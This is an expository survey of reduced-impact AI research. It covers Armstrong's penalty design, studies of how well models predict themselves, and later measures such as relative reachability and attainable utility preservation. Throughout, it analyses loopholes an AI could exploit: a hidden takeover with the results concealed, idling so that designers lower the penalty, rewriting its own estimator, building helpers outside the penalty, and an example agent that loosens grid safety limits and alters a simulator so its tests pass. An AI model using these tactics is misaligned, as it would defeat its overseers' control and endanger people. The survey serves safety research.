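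Singh and colleagues also re-examined whether models can detect tampering. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reported that Claude models sometimes noticed when experimenters directly altered their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added cases where only the wording of the prompt pushed a model towards a concept. Four open-weight models, whose parameters are public, often mistook these cases for internal tampering, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues had no access to the original Claude model. The result still matters for the comet design because Armstrong worried that something might hack P′, and an AI that can't tell an altered estimator from an unusual input would struggle to protect P′.

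### Predicting success

A model's predictions of its own success are easier to check, because they can be compared with the result of the task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports that every model tested was overconfident, although most could distinguish likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the two apart, except in the Claude family. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps, and models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

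The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but they were bad decisions because the estimates were too optimistic. A reduced-impact AI could fail in the same way, by correctly minimising a penalty that it has underestimated, as with the probe disguised as a rock.

AI agents can still overestimate their chance of success after finishing a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated the chance that they had succeeded after doing the work. Agents based on Google's Gemini gave an average estimate of 77%, but only 22% of them had succeeded.

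An outside predictor may do as well as a model predicting itself. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Neither had an advantage in judging its own answers, and the stronger model's greater knowledge mattered more than whose answers it was judging. This is discouraging for using P′ to predict P, because P′ is always the weaker reasoner.

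A model's internal activity may contain a better forecast than the one it states. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used linear probes to predict whether a model would reach a correct answer, and found a signal within the first few tokens (pieces of text) of its reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) often predicted the final action of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B before the model started to reason. Designers might therefore do better to read P′'s estimate from the AI's internal activity than to ask the AI for it. To fit the probe, they would first need cases where they knew P's answer.

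### Predicting what more thinking would conclude

The experiment closest to the reflection principle asks models what they would conclude if they reasoned for longer. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, used 196 ethical dilemmas with two possible actions, chosen because three other models disagreed about them. The experiment compared three sets of probabilities:

- The model reasoned step by step and then gave a probability for each action, and the experimenters averaged ten such runs.
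- Without reasoning, the model predicted the probabilities it would give after reasoning.
- Without reasoning, the model gave its own immediate probabilities.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the prediction was on average much closer to the reasoned probabilities than the immediate answer was, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Across all the tasks, which also included predicting a particular word of a future reply, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

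This is evidence that a model can anticipate some effects of further reasoning, but the GPT-5.2 result has a simpler explanation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so a model could improve its score by becoming less certain. If it would give an action a probability of 60% after reasoning, an immediate answer of 95% has a divergence of about 0.56, while an uninformative 50% has a divergence of 0.02. If the question about its future self merely made GPT-5.2 more cautious, its score would improve without any self-knowledge. A good control would be to move the immediate answers towards 50% and see whether the model's prediction was still closer to its answer after reasoning.

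When the researchers asked a different model, Qwen3-32B, about its future self, its attention spread more widely over the dilemma, and they conjecture that this produced a broader analysis. If so, the model may simply have answered the dilemma more carefully. The dilemmas also have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the reasoned probabilities were better than the immediate ones.

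### Is longer reasoning better reasoning?

A model that thinks for longer is a convenient substitute for P, but it isn't always a better judge. *Don't Think Twice!* (2025) varied the number of tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use to reason about statements on climate science. Its accuracy rose from 41.7% with no reasoning to 45.0% with a modest amount, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

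Longer reasoning also tends to reinforce the view a model starts with. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested six models on forecasting questions, controversial opinions and decisions about whether to accept research papers. A separate model read each stage of the reasoning and estimated how confident the reasoner was. If current beliefs matched the average of later ones, as van Fraassen's rule requires, nobody could predict the direction of a change from the starting belief alone. He and colleagues fitted the line

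change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

where M should be 0. It was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, and averaged about 0.10 on the controversial opinions. At that value, a belief that starts at 80% will on average move 6 points further upwards in one step than a belief that starts at 20%.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that noisy belief estimates bias this kind of test. However, purely random errors would lower M, because overestimating the starting belief makes the later change look smaller. Such errors are therefore unlikely to explain the positive scores.

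This pattern makes a model's later opinion easier to predict but gives less reason to agree with it. On the forecasting questions, set-ups with a larger M in either direction were generally less accurate. P′ could use the pattern to predict the view of a similar model that reasons for longer, but it should correct for the bias before adopting that view, as Briggs's version of van Fraassen's rule allows.

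### What a direct test would look like

To test the reflection principle directly, researchers would ask a model to forecast the probabilities that a stronger model would give, or that the model itself would give with far more thinking time. The questions should have definite answers, and extra thinking should make a real difference to the model's responses. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models produced 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer, so on many ordinary questions a forecaster could do well by giving its quick answer. The decisions in *Late but Valuable* (2026) are better suited to the test. On 1,200 decisions about whether to accept or continue, Haiku 5.5 chose the best action 668 times with thinking and 74 times without it.

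*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) gives a formal definition of one possible target, the chance that a model will end with answer a when it has not yet begun to reason about question Q:

p₀(a) = Σ p(c|Q) × p(a|Q,c)

The sum runs over every chain of reasoning c the model might produce. In practice, researchers estimate it by running the model many times and counting the answers. This measures how often the model reaches each conclusion, whereas P's output is a probability. A closer test would therefore do as Naphade and colleagues did and ask for a prediction of the probability the stronger reasoner will state.

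The forecasts would also have to beat other predictors, including models of similar strength and the forecaster's own immediate answers. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) describes a simple statistical baseline for predicting whether a model will solve a problem. It treats each block of computing time as a fresh attempt with probability q of success, so the chance of solving the problem within K blocks is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. For example, a 10% chance per block becomes about 65% after ten. A model that can detect its own progress should be able to forecast more accurately, because this baseline ignores progress made in earlier blocks.

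Naphade and colleagues have run a version of the test for a model's own longer reasoning, though the dilemmas they used limit the results. Searches of recent papers found no experiment in which a model forecasts a stronger model's probabilities, though one may exist. They also found none in which a model forecasts how much more likely a stronger reasoner would consider some evidence to be if an AI had run than if it had not, which Armstrong's penalty requires. A small simulated world would be a good place to start, because a program could calculate P's answer exactly.

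Researchers would have to test P′ on plans that an agent picked for their low estimated penalty, because good results on randomly chosen questions wouldn't show how accurate P′ is on the plans an AI would choose. Suppose P would detect a probe however it was disguised, but P′ wrongly predicts that P would miss 1% of the disguises. An AI that considers 1,000 disguises will find about ten that seem to carry no extra penalty, and it will prefer those.

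## The task goal, the penalty weight and whether the agent keeps them

Accurate forecasts give the agent a correct value of R, but its actions also depend on the task goal u and the penalty weight μ. The designers must supply both before they switch the agent on, and the agent must keep using them afterwards.

### What the goal has to contain

Armstrong and Levinstein want a task goal with an upper bound that isn't too difficult to approach. A bound alone isn't enough. If a paperclip goal kept rising until the AI had made a million billion clips, at a gram per clip the AI would need about half of the world's yearly steel production to reach the maximum. A useful batch of a thousand clips would score one trillionth of that maximum, so almost all of the goal's value would lie in plans that seize factories and mines. If the cap is a thousand clips, the same batch scores the maximum, and a takeover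 can only make the AI a little more certain of reaching it.

The goal also has to refer to the task the designers have in mind. In the comments on *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong said that people can already program goals such as winning a chess match or checking whether a swimmer is drowning. He relied on the penalty to make such goals safe, but the penalty doesn't prevent bad solutions that change very little. For example, an AI could remove the spam from an account by deleting every message, which would satisfy a carelessly written goal and barely affect the rest of the world.

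A description of success can be safe as an assumption but dangerous as a goal. In Armstrong and Levinstein's stock-picking scheme, both forecasts assume that the owners later announce that the advice was good. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that "ensure the announcement happens" would be a very dangerous goal, since an AI could presumably force the owners to make it. The assumption is safe because the AI then has to imitate a world in which it is off and nobody is forcing anyone.

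Adding terms to the goal can also backfire. A commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* wanted the AI to act freely inside its box but gain nothing from the world outside. The proposed formula gave two points for a paperclip in an imaginary world where the AI can't affect anything outside the box, and subtracted one point for a paperclip in the real world. An ordinary run scores 2 − 1 = 1. But the commenter realised that the AI could avoid most of the penalty, and score almost 2, by dropping a meteor on itself in the real world.

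### How much information a safe goal needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much designers would have to tell a very capable agent to make its goal safe. In the paper's model, the score the agent receives for each outcome only approximates how much the designers value that outcome. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the plan with the highest expected score.

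They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen goal may rearrange the whole world. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V†, which lies between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, the goal must contain at least this much information about what the designers value:

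bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V + σ/2)

V and σ are the average and standard deviation of the true value when the agent maximises a goal chosen without any information. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins with these probabilities of heads. The probability p is how likely a capable agent would be to achieve the outcome that is easiest to reach, averaged over the environments it might face.

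A toy example in the paper shows why the formula multiplies the two factors. One outcome in a thousand is safe, and the outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be achievable. The designers don't know which, so the goal has to rank a safe outcome first in as many groups as possible. A goal chosen at random would do so in one group in a thousand. Raising this to half the groups takes about 4 bits per group, or 4 million bits in total.

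That is only half a megabyte, about the length of a novel. Marklund and colleagues suggest figures that make the requirement prohibitive for an AI that maintains a company's software. Each outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the goal might need millions or billions of fallback outcomes. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an AI that runs an energy grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

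The theorem assumes that the agent can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of any other, which is very unlike human values. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups of equally good outcomes. They argue that this hardly reduces the requirement if similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same environments. But one group, "the world goes on much as it would have anyway", is almost always achievable, because the agent can do nothing. With that group included, p is close to 1 and the multiplier disappears.

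Reduced impact works only if such a group exists and the agent can recognise it. The theorem applies only to goals that score outcomes without reference to the environment, so it doesn't cover the full formula u − μR, where R compares the outcome with a baseline that depends on the environment. The designers can leave out most of the description of a safe world because the agent's forecast of the baseline supplies it.

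### Choosing μ

Once the designers have settled on u and R, the value of μ decides which plan scores highest. Consider three plans:

| Plan | u | R |
|---|---|---|
| Take over | 1 | 1 |
| Modest act | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The modest act beats doing nothing if 0.99 − 0.01μ is greater than 0, which requires μ to be below 99. It beats the takeover if 0.99 − 0.01μ is greater than 1 − μ, which requires μ to be above about 0.01. The upper limit is nearly 10,000 times the lower one, which leaves plenty of room for error.

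This changes if people hear that the AI did something. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people might report and comment on the news, which could affect economic policy, philosophy and the whole future development of AI. Suppose this raises the modest act's R to 0.9, and its u is also 0.9. It then scores 0.9 × (1 − μ), while the takeover scores 1 − μ. No μ makes the modest act the best choice, because the takeover scores higher if μ is below 1, both scores are negative and the agent does nothing if μ is above 1, and all three plans tie if μ is exactly 1.

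In general, the modest act can be chosen for some μ only if it achieves more of the task per unit of impact than the takeover does. A measure with no upper limit could help. If the takeover's R were 1,000, the modest act, with u and R both at 0.9, would be chosen for any μ between about 0.0001 and 1. However, the measure must still give the two acts different values. Armstrong's ratio depends on how clearly the future slice reveals the AI, and a well-documented success might reveal it as clearly as a conquered solar system.

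The designers won't know these numbers in advance. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then gradually reducing it until the AI does something useful. They warn that a million reductions might have no effect and the next might take the AI straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour. For example, if the news raises the modest act's R to 0.88 and its u is still 0.9, the agent chooses it only when μ is between about 0.83 and 1.02. Designers who start at 100 and keep halving μ will go from 1.56, where the agent does nothing, to 0.78, where it takes over.

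Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result about a similar trade-off. Their agent maximises

λ × (expected score) − D(P ‖ P₀)

where P is the agent's distribution over plans, and P₀ picks at random among the best plans available to someone with no information. Dividing by λ gives the form u − μR, with μ equal to 1/λ. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a goal containing very little information can produce better results than P₀ for some λ. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", because the agent has to be constrained by the right amount.

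The theorem doesn't give that amount, and the change from safe to dangerous can still be abrupt. Suppose P₀ includes a million equally likely plans, and the flawed goal gives a score of 1 to a single takeover plan and 0 to the rest. The agent then takes over about 2% of the time when μ is 0.1 and 99.8% of the time when μ is 0.05.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives safety strict priority over the task. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five separate goals, including deference to humans, low impact (through a version of attainable utility preservation, a later impact measure) and the task. The weights are far enough apart that the smallest impact that counts lowers the agent's score by more than the whole range of the task reward. In the example in the table, this would require μ to be above 100,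 and the modest act would score less than doing nothing. The agent would therefore do the job only if the measure assigned the job zero impact.

### Staying idle to get a lower penalty

A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* asked how the designers would choose the penalty weight μ, and saw a danger in starting with a high value and lowering it. The AI could refuse to act, "Ultimatum Game style", so that the next version would have a lower μ. (In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the second player refuses.) The AI could keep refusing until μ was too low to restrain it, unless people caught on. Armstrong had already written in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* that AIs shouldn't be able to use deliberate inaction to get people to set the penalty too low.

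The penalty may not discourage this at all. Suppose μ is 50, so the modest act in the table scores 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49. If the AI stays idle, the designers lower μ to 0.005, and the next version takes over and achieves a u of 1. From outside the room, an idle AI looks the same as one that was never turned on, so in the baseline the designers would also have lowered μ and the next version would also have taken over. The two futures match, so R is about 0. If u gives the first AI credit for what the next version achieves, idling scores about 1.

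Armstrong replied that his barriers against acausal trade, or variants of them, could prevent this. The basic barrier subtracts the amount of u the AI would expect if it had never been turned on. In this example, that amount is the same whether the AI works or idles, so subtracting it doesn't change which option scores higher. A simpler solution is a goal that counts only what happens during the current run, so that an idle run scores 0.

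### The hidden takeover

The reader who proposed the "cover-up AI" in the comments on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* argued that people will respond to anything useful an AI produces, and that this will change the future. The AI could reduce its penalty for that change by taking over in secret and hiding the result.

Suppose an honest success has a u of 0.99 and, because of the news, an R of 0.9, while a hidden takeover has a u of 0.9999 and an R of 0.3. The takeover has a higher u and a lower R, so no value of μ will make the AI choose the honest success. Raising μ above about 3.3 only makes the AI do nothing.

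Armstrong replied that the AI can't hide the takeover from itself. If the disciple is sure to succeed at whatever the master programs it to do, then the probability of a discreet takeover is 1 if the disciple receives its code and 0 if it doesn't. The same is true of a blatant takeover, so Armstrong expected both to have the same high R.

The reader objected that R compares detailed futures, which the AI can't predict exactly. Each plan leads to a range of possible futures, and the range for a discreet takeover might be more like the range for no AI. Armstrong is right if a "future" includes everything, and the reader is right if it includes only what people would notice.

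If everything is included, the AI can also distinguish a future with news of its success from one without it, so an honest success might reach the maximum R of 2 as well. The takeover would then have the same penalty and a slightly higher u, and again no value of μ would make the AI choose the honest success.

The original experiment avoids this problem because nobody watches and the bomb destroys the paperclip. Another commenter pointed out that making the clip should then have a vastly lower R than either kind of takeover. The cover-up becomes attractive to the AI only when people want to use what it makes.

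### Why the exempt message is unsafe

Exempting the output channel O from the penalty removes the AI's reason to hide its success. Armstrong considered adding a camera feed to the exempt channel so that people could watch the AI work, although he warned that filming it wasn't safe. But the exemption covers every consequence of the message sent through O, good or bad.

Suppose the message persuades people to build a machine that destroys a city. The machine destroys the city both in the forecast where the AI sent the message and in the forecast where random gas typed it. The forecasts match, so the penalty is as low as it would be for harmless coordinates.

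Only the goal u and the physical limits on O restrict what the AI writes. A goal such as "save all humans" may be a weak restriction. One commenter on *Reduced impact AI* had met people who could argue lucidly that destroying a particular city would benefit humanity, partly by making later extinction events less likely.

Another commenter argued that deciding which messages to allow could be as hard as building a general AI. The AI may have nothing useful to say if the range is too narrow, and it can pursue its goal without limit through the channel if the range is too wide. The commenter thought no range was safe for a request like "build me a friendly AI".

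In a later exchange, a commenter suggested allowing only one bit, so that the AI could only approve or reject a plan. This would make it very hard for the AI to escape through the channel, but each use would add another bit of influence. The commenter therefore wondered about asking only for answers that people can check, such as unique solutions to hard mathematical puzzles. People could then be more confident that the AI hadn't hidden part of a longer message in its answers.

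Armstrong suggested applying a reduced penalty to effects through O. This might discourage needless influence, but it wouldn't make the comet message safe, because saving the Earth changes the future about as much as wrecking it does.

### If the agent alters P′

An ordinary utility function gives each outcome a value that doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. But in the formula u − μR, the AI calculates R with its own estimator, P′, so two AIs could bring about the same future and get different scores because one had expected a greater impact. Armstrong and Levinstein cite Steve Omohundro's argument that a goal of this kind is unstable, meaning that an agent will try to change it if it can. They add that combining a stable goal with an unstable one gives an unstable goal, so u − μR is unstable even if u is an ordinary utility function.

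If an AI with μ at 50 can rewrite P′ so that its forecasts with and without the AI are always identical, it would then calculate an R of 0 for everything and could take over without penalty. Whether it has a reason to do this depends on which version of P′ it uses to score the plan. If it uses the R that the rewritten P′ will produce, the takeover scores 1 and the modest act scores 0.49. If it uses its current P′, it foresees the takeover, calculates an R of 1, and scores the plan at −49.

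The designers partly determine this by how they define P′. If they define it as "that box over there", the formula will use whatever output the AI makes the box produce. If they define it by its code, no change to the machine can alter what the formula refers to. Armstrong observed in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* that defining P′ by its code makes u − μR a proper utility function. The AI would happen to use the same program for its own forecasts, but the formula wouldn't require it to.

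The AI could still evade the penalty without changing P′. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that another part of the AI might make implicit probability estimates, or that the processing of data before it reaches P′ might matter a great deal. Suppose a filter compresses the AI's observations and the formula refers loosely to "the filtered data". The AI could change the filter to discard whatever would reveal a large impact.

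Armstrong also thought that the comet design's formula would probably need changes to allow reasonable self-improvement.

### Would successors inherit the penalty?

Armstrong and Levinstein argue in general terms that self-modification shouldn't matter. Whatever an AI's future copies do is a consequence of its own actions, so an AI committed to low impact will make sure that their impact is at least as low. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* thought this gave the design an advantage over physical confinement, because a more intelligent AI is better at escaping from a box but also better at keeping its impact low, provided it preserves its goals. Armstrong agreed, and compared this to having the AI design its own box.

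Armstrong and Levinstein weren't fully reassured by the argument and thought some bad programming could still be disastrous. The argument depends on the AI judging its successors by its present penalty, as in the case where the takeover scored −49. Even then, the AI has a reason to prevent only the effects it can foresee. It doesn't need to copy the penalty into a successor that it expects to be harmless, so if P′ is wrong about that successor, there may be nothing else to restrain it.

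To forbid successors and subagents altogether, the designers would first have to define them. In his September 2015 post *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong asks whether an employee is a subagent, and describes a pile of rocks with water running through it that could be conceptual art or a slow computer. His best idea was to define subagents as intelligences that can plan and react, but an AI could avoid this definition by building subagents that don't react in the specified way.

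Armstrong gives another example in *Tackling the subagent problem* (January 2016). Suppose the designers require the AI to have little influence if it stops running, so that no subagent can continue its work. The AI then has a reason to build powerful subagents that will carefully reverse their own influence if someone destroys the AI. Armstrong thought that reduced-impact methods could prevent subagents by requiring the AI's interventions not to be disruptive. This avoids defining a subagent, but it relies on the same penalty that a modified agent might no longer have.

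### What no general test can decide

One of Nayebi's theorems concerns an agent that maximises a single stream of rewards and can tamper with it by taking an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. Nayebi proves that no reward function for such an agent can guarantee corrigibility in every environment of this kind. The agent has a similar incentive to an AI whose formula refers to a box it can rewire, whereas an AI whose formula refers to fixed code would gain nothing from changing the number its machine reports.

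In Nayebi's design, every copy inherits the five goals word for word. An attacker could still overwrite them, and Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every modified agent and environment, whether the agent would ever violate corrigibility.

The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it, does nothing else while it runs, and commits a catastrophic act if it stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which is impossible. Nayebi extends the result to checkers that can use current proposals for overseeing AI, such as debates between AIs.

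The same proof works if the catastrophic act is a high-impact takeover. For example, an agent could be designed to search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and to take over the world if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether this agent is safe.

The theorem rules out a checker that works for every agent, but designers may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe. A reduced-impact AI could refuse to build any successor it couldn't prove safe. But this would limit it to fairly simple successors, and Löb's theorem makes it hard for the AI to prove that a successor is safe if it reasons the same way the AI does.

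Nayebi also argues that safety can be checked efficiently, using random sampling, if the checker considers only a limited number of steps. As stated, the result covers agents whose chance of misbehaving within that limit is exactly zero, which sampling can't establish. For example, an agent could guess the answer to a puzzle with 40 yes-or-no choices and misbehave only if it guessed right. If the puzzle has one solution, the agent misbehaves about once in a trillion runs, so sampling would almost certainly miss it. To certify that the chance is zero, the checker would have to prove that the puzzle has no solution, and no known method does that efficiently for every such puzzle.

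## Later impact measures and the assumptions they trade

Armstrong's penalty depends on traces in the distant future and on what an ideal reasoner, which nobody can run, would conclude from them. Later impact measures mostly depend on what the agent could still do after an action. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer reach any future in which the vase is whole, and it can work this out without considering distant traces or an ideal reasoner. This removes some of the hardest assumptions in Armstrong's design but introduces others.

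### Losing access to states

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability in their 2018 paper comparing baselines. The reachability of a state is γᴺ, where N is the number of moves the agent needs to reach it and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. A state one move away scores nearly 1, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. If outcomes depend on chance, reachability is the average of γᴺ under the plan that makes this average highest. As γ approaches 1, the average approaches the probability of ever reaching the state.

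The agent could simply check whether it can still return to the baseline, but Naiff and Goel note that this treats all irreversible actions alike. Relative reachability instead compares access to each of the world's n states:

R = (1/n) Σ max( reach(baseline → s) − reach(current → s), 0 )

In a room of three squares by three, a robot can push a box but not pull it, and the box starts on the centre square. The box can be on any of nine squares and the robot on any of the other eight, so the room has 72 states. With γ at 1, the robot can reach all of them from the start. If it pushes the box against a wall, it can't move the box away again, because it would have to push from inside the wall. It can only slide the box along the wall into either corner, which leaves 24 reachable states and gives a penalty of 48/72, or about 0.67. Then pushing the box into a corner leaves 8 states and raises the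 penalty to 0.89. Walking around the box incurs no penalty. The simpler check would give both pushes the maximum penalty of 1.

For this calculation, the agent needs a list of states, a model that predicts which of them it can reach, and a no-op action to supply the baseline. A grid world's program includes all three. The calculation doesn't involve a switch event, a future slice or a stronger judge. In the original tests, relative reachability with the stepwise inaction baseline succeeded in grid worlds, including the one with the falling vase.

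### Keeping other goals attainable

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP) in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They treated the choice of a task goal as a repeated game, in which designers can correct a goal that turns out to be wrong. As *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains, a correction is futile if the agent has already made the right goal impossible to pursue. AUP therefore penalizes changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals:

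R = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(∅)

Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ is the no-op. The agent maximises its task reward minus μR.

Suppose the robot stands in the same room, just below the box, and has two auxiliary goals, to get the box into the top right corner and to get it into the bottom left. A goal that takes N moves is worth 0.9ᴺ. If the robot first waits for one move, it needs five moves in all for the first goal and seven for the second, so they are worth 0.59 and 0.48. If it pushes the box up, it needs only four moves for the first goal, which is worth 0.66, but it can never achieve the second. The penalty for pushing is (0.07 + 0.48) / (0.59 + 0.48), or about 0.51. The penalty for stepping one square to the right is only about 0.1.

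Attainable utility preservation (AUP) counts both gains and losses in the agent's ability to achieve a goal as impact, whereas relative reachability counts only losses in its ability to reach states. Naiff and Goel point out that counting gains discourages the agent from gathering power or improving itself, since both would make many goals easier to achieve.

Turner and his colleagues also ran their tests in grid worlds. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* reports that AUP produced cautious but effective behaviour even with randomly generated auxiliary goals, and that its variants compared favourably with a reachability method. Random goals can work in the small room because a box stuck against a wall interferes with most goals that involve the box.

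AUP needs auxiliary goals, a no-op and reliable estimates of Q, but not a list of every state. Like relative reachability, it needs neither the future slice nor P. The estimates of Q resemble the reflection principle, because Q describes what the agent would achieve with the best possible plan, which it can't calculate in a large world. An agent that gets the password to a data centre but hasn't worked out how useful the password is will calculate almost no change in its abilities, and so almost no penalty. In a grid world, however, researchers can check the estimates by letting the agent try its plans.

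### Air molecules

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, and randomly chosen auxiliary goals are no more selective. Such measures are value-neutral, meaning they don't distinguish changes that matter from changes that don't. Designers therefore don't have to list what people care about, but the measure may count irrelevant details, such as the positions of air molecules.

Suppose a robot's model tracks and exactly predicts every molecule. Waving an arm stirs the air in a way the robot can never undo. The robot loses access to nearly every exact state it could have reached, and gains access to others that differ only in their molecules. Breaking a vase does the same. Both actions get almost the same penalty, so no value of μ can allow one and prevent the other.

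The problem is smaller if the robot's model treats the air as random. Any particular arrangement of molecules is then about as likely whether or not the robot waves, so waving incurs almost no penalty. Breaking the vase is still penalized, because it makes every arrangement that includes a whole vase unreachable. Relative reachability, like Armstrong's penalty, therefore works better when the agent can't predict too well.

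Krakovna and colleagues' definitions offer another remedy. One version gives the agent partial credit of e^(−δ) for getting close to a target state, where δ is the distance between that state and the one the agent reaches. If δ leaves out air molecules, so does the penalty. But somebody has to choose δ, and it must still make sense if the agent's model of physics replaces molecules with something more fundamental. With AUP, the designers can choose auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with air, but this also requires them to decide what matters.

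Naiff and Goel accept that any useful impact measure has to draw on human values, but they expect this to be easier than teaching an AI all of those values. People who disagree about whether an invasion was good can agree that it had a large impact. If they disagree about the impact, the agent can use the higher estimate, since overestimating impact usually only makes the agent somewhat less useful. With enough people, however, this could let one very anxious person stop the agent from doing anything. The measure can also include features that few people value for their own sake, such as the moon, because its disappearance would affect many things they do value.

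A value-neutral measure may also protect things nobody thought to list. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, observe that the world without the agent carries information about what people want. People have shaped that world to suit themselves, and they evolved to need what it contains, such as oxygen. An agent that stays close to this baseline preserves those benefits without knowing what they are. Relative reachability uses only part of this information, because it gives access to states nobody would want as much weight as access to the present one.

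### A helper outside the penalty

Both measures depend on what the agent itself can do, which leaves a loophole that Armstrong analysed in 2020 and Naiff and Goel summarise. AUP would penalise an agent for gaining the power to take over a factory. Suppose the agent instead builds a helper that takes over the factory, ignores the agent's orders and leaves the agent able to do about as much as before. The agent's auxiliary goals are no easier or harder to achieve, so R stays near 0 while the helper pursues the task without limit.

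This works only if the agent does not control the helper once it starts to act, and if building the helper does not change the auxiliary values much. If the agent did control the helper, the helper's abilities would count as the agent's own. Naiff and Goel consider these restrictions loose, and add that the agent could persuade a person to do the work instead of building anything.

The helper is less useful against relative reachability, which doesn't penalize gaining abilities. But an agent that becomes powerful enough can avoid the reachability penalty without a helper. It can smash the vase and keep the ability to make an identical one, so every state stays reachable.

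One way to avoid this loophole is to measure changes in the world instead of changes in the agent's options. Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of variables would change if a factory were ruined, whoever ruined it, and a helper's probes would be as visible in the future slice as the agent's own. Armstrong's designs therefore avoid the loophole, but they require a better understanding of physics.

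Another reply is to protect other people's interests directly. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the related criticism that AUP and the future-task approach protect only the agent's own options. Its design first rules out actions that exceed a limit on harm to those the agent affects, then uses the task goal to choose among the rest. The limit covers a helper's actions if the agent can foresee them. However, designers must specify what counts as harm, which a value-neutral measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

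### Worlds the agent can't fully see

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that existing impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments, such as grid worlds, because they require states to be observable, as when a robot can tell exactly which state it is in. Advanced agents will work in open-ended environments that nobody can observe completely. Osogami notes that little research has addressed impact measures for partly observed environments.

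Nayebi offers a version of AUP for such worlds, as one of the five goals of the corrigible agent. It compares beliefs instead of states:

R = (1/k) Σ | E[uᵢ | b] − E[uᵢ | b′] |

Here b is the agent's belief about the state before it acts, b′ is its belief afterwards, and each of the k auxiliary utilities uᵢ ranges from 0 to 1. One such utility might be 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. If an action lowers the agent's confidence that the switch works from 90% to 50% and leaves the only other auxiliary utility unchanged, R is 0.2.

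The baseline is an imaginary action that leaves the world as it is, so the agent can be penalized for changes it didn't cause, as with the starting-state baseline. The formula also doesn't distinguish changing the world from learning about it. If a person's reply convinces the agent that a door it thought might be open is locked, the change in its belief raises R, even though the door hasn't moved.

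Nayebi's first theorem concerns a one-round game in which the agent can act immediately, propose an action and wait for a human overseer's approval, or shut itself down. If the weights on the five goals are far enough apart, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the off-switch working, tells the truth and keeps R at 0. It pursues the task only within those limits. This doesn't guarantee a good result, because a careless overseer might approve something harmful. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that the overseer rejects every proposal that looks worse than shutting down.

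A further theorem covers T rounds and goals that the agent has learned imperfectly. It bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or has a measurable impact:

Pr(failure) ≤ ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

ε combines the errors in the learned goals and in the agent's planning, C depends on the weights, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The last factor can be enormous. With γ at 0.1 and ten rounds, it is 1,111,111,111, so the theorem says nothing useful unless the errors are extremely small.

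A larger γ would reduce this factor, but the proof requires each safety margin to exceed anything the agent might gain in later rounds. According to Nayebi, the choice of weights alone can achieve this only if γ is below one third at best, but even that limit seems too generous. The margin that protects low impact is no larger than its weight, α₄. The possible later gain is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, and that sum is more than 4α₄ because the three safety goals above low impact have larger weights. So γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, which means γ must be below one ninth. With γ that low, a reward five rounds away counts for less than 1/59,000 of a reward now. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards.

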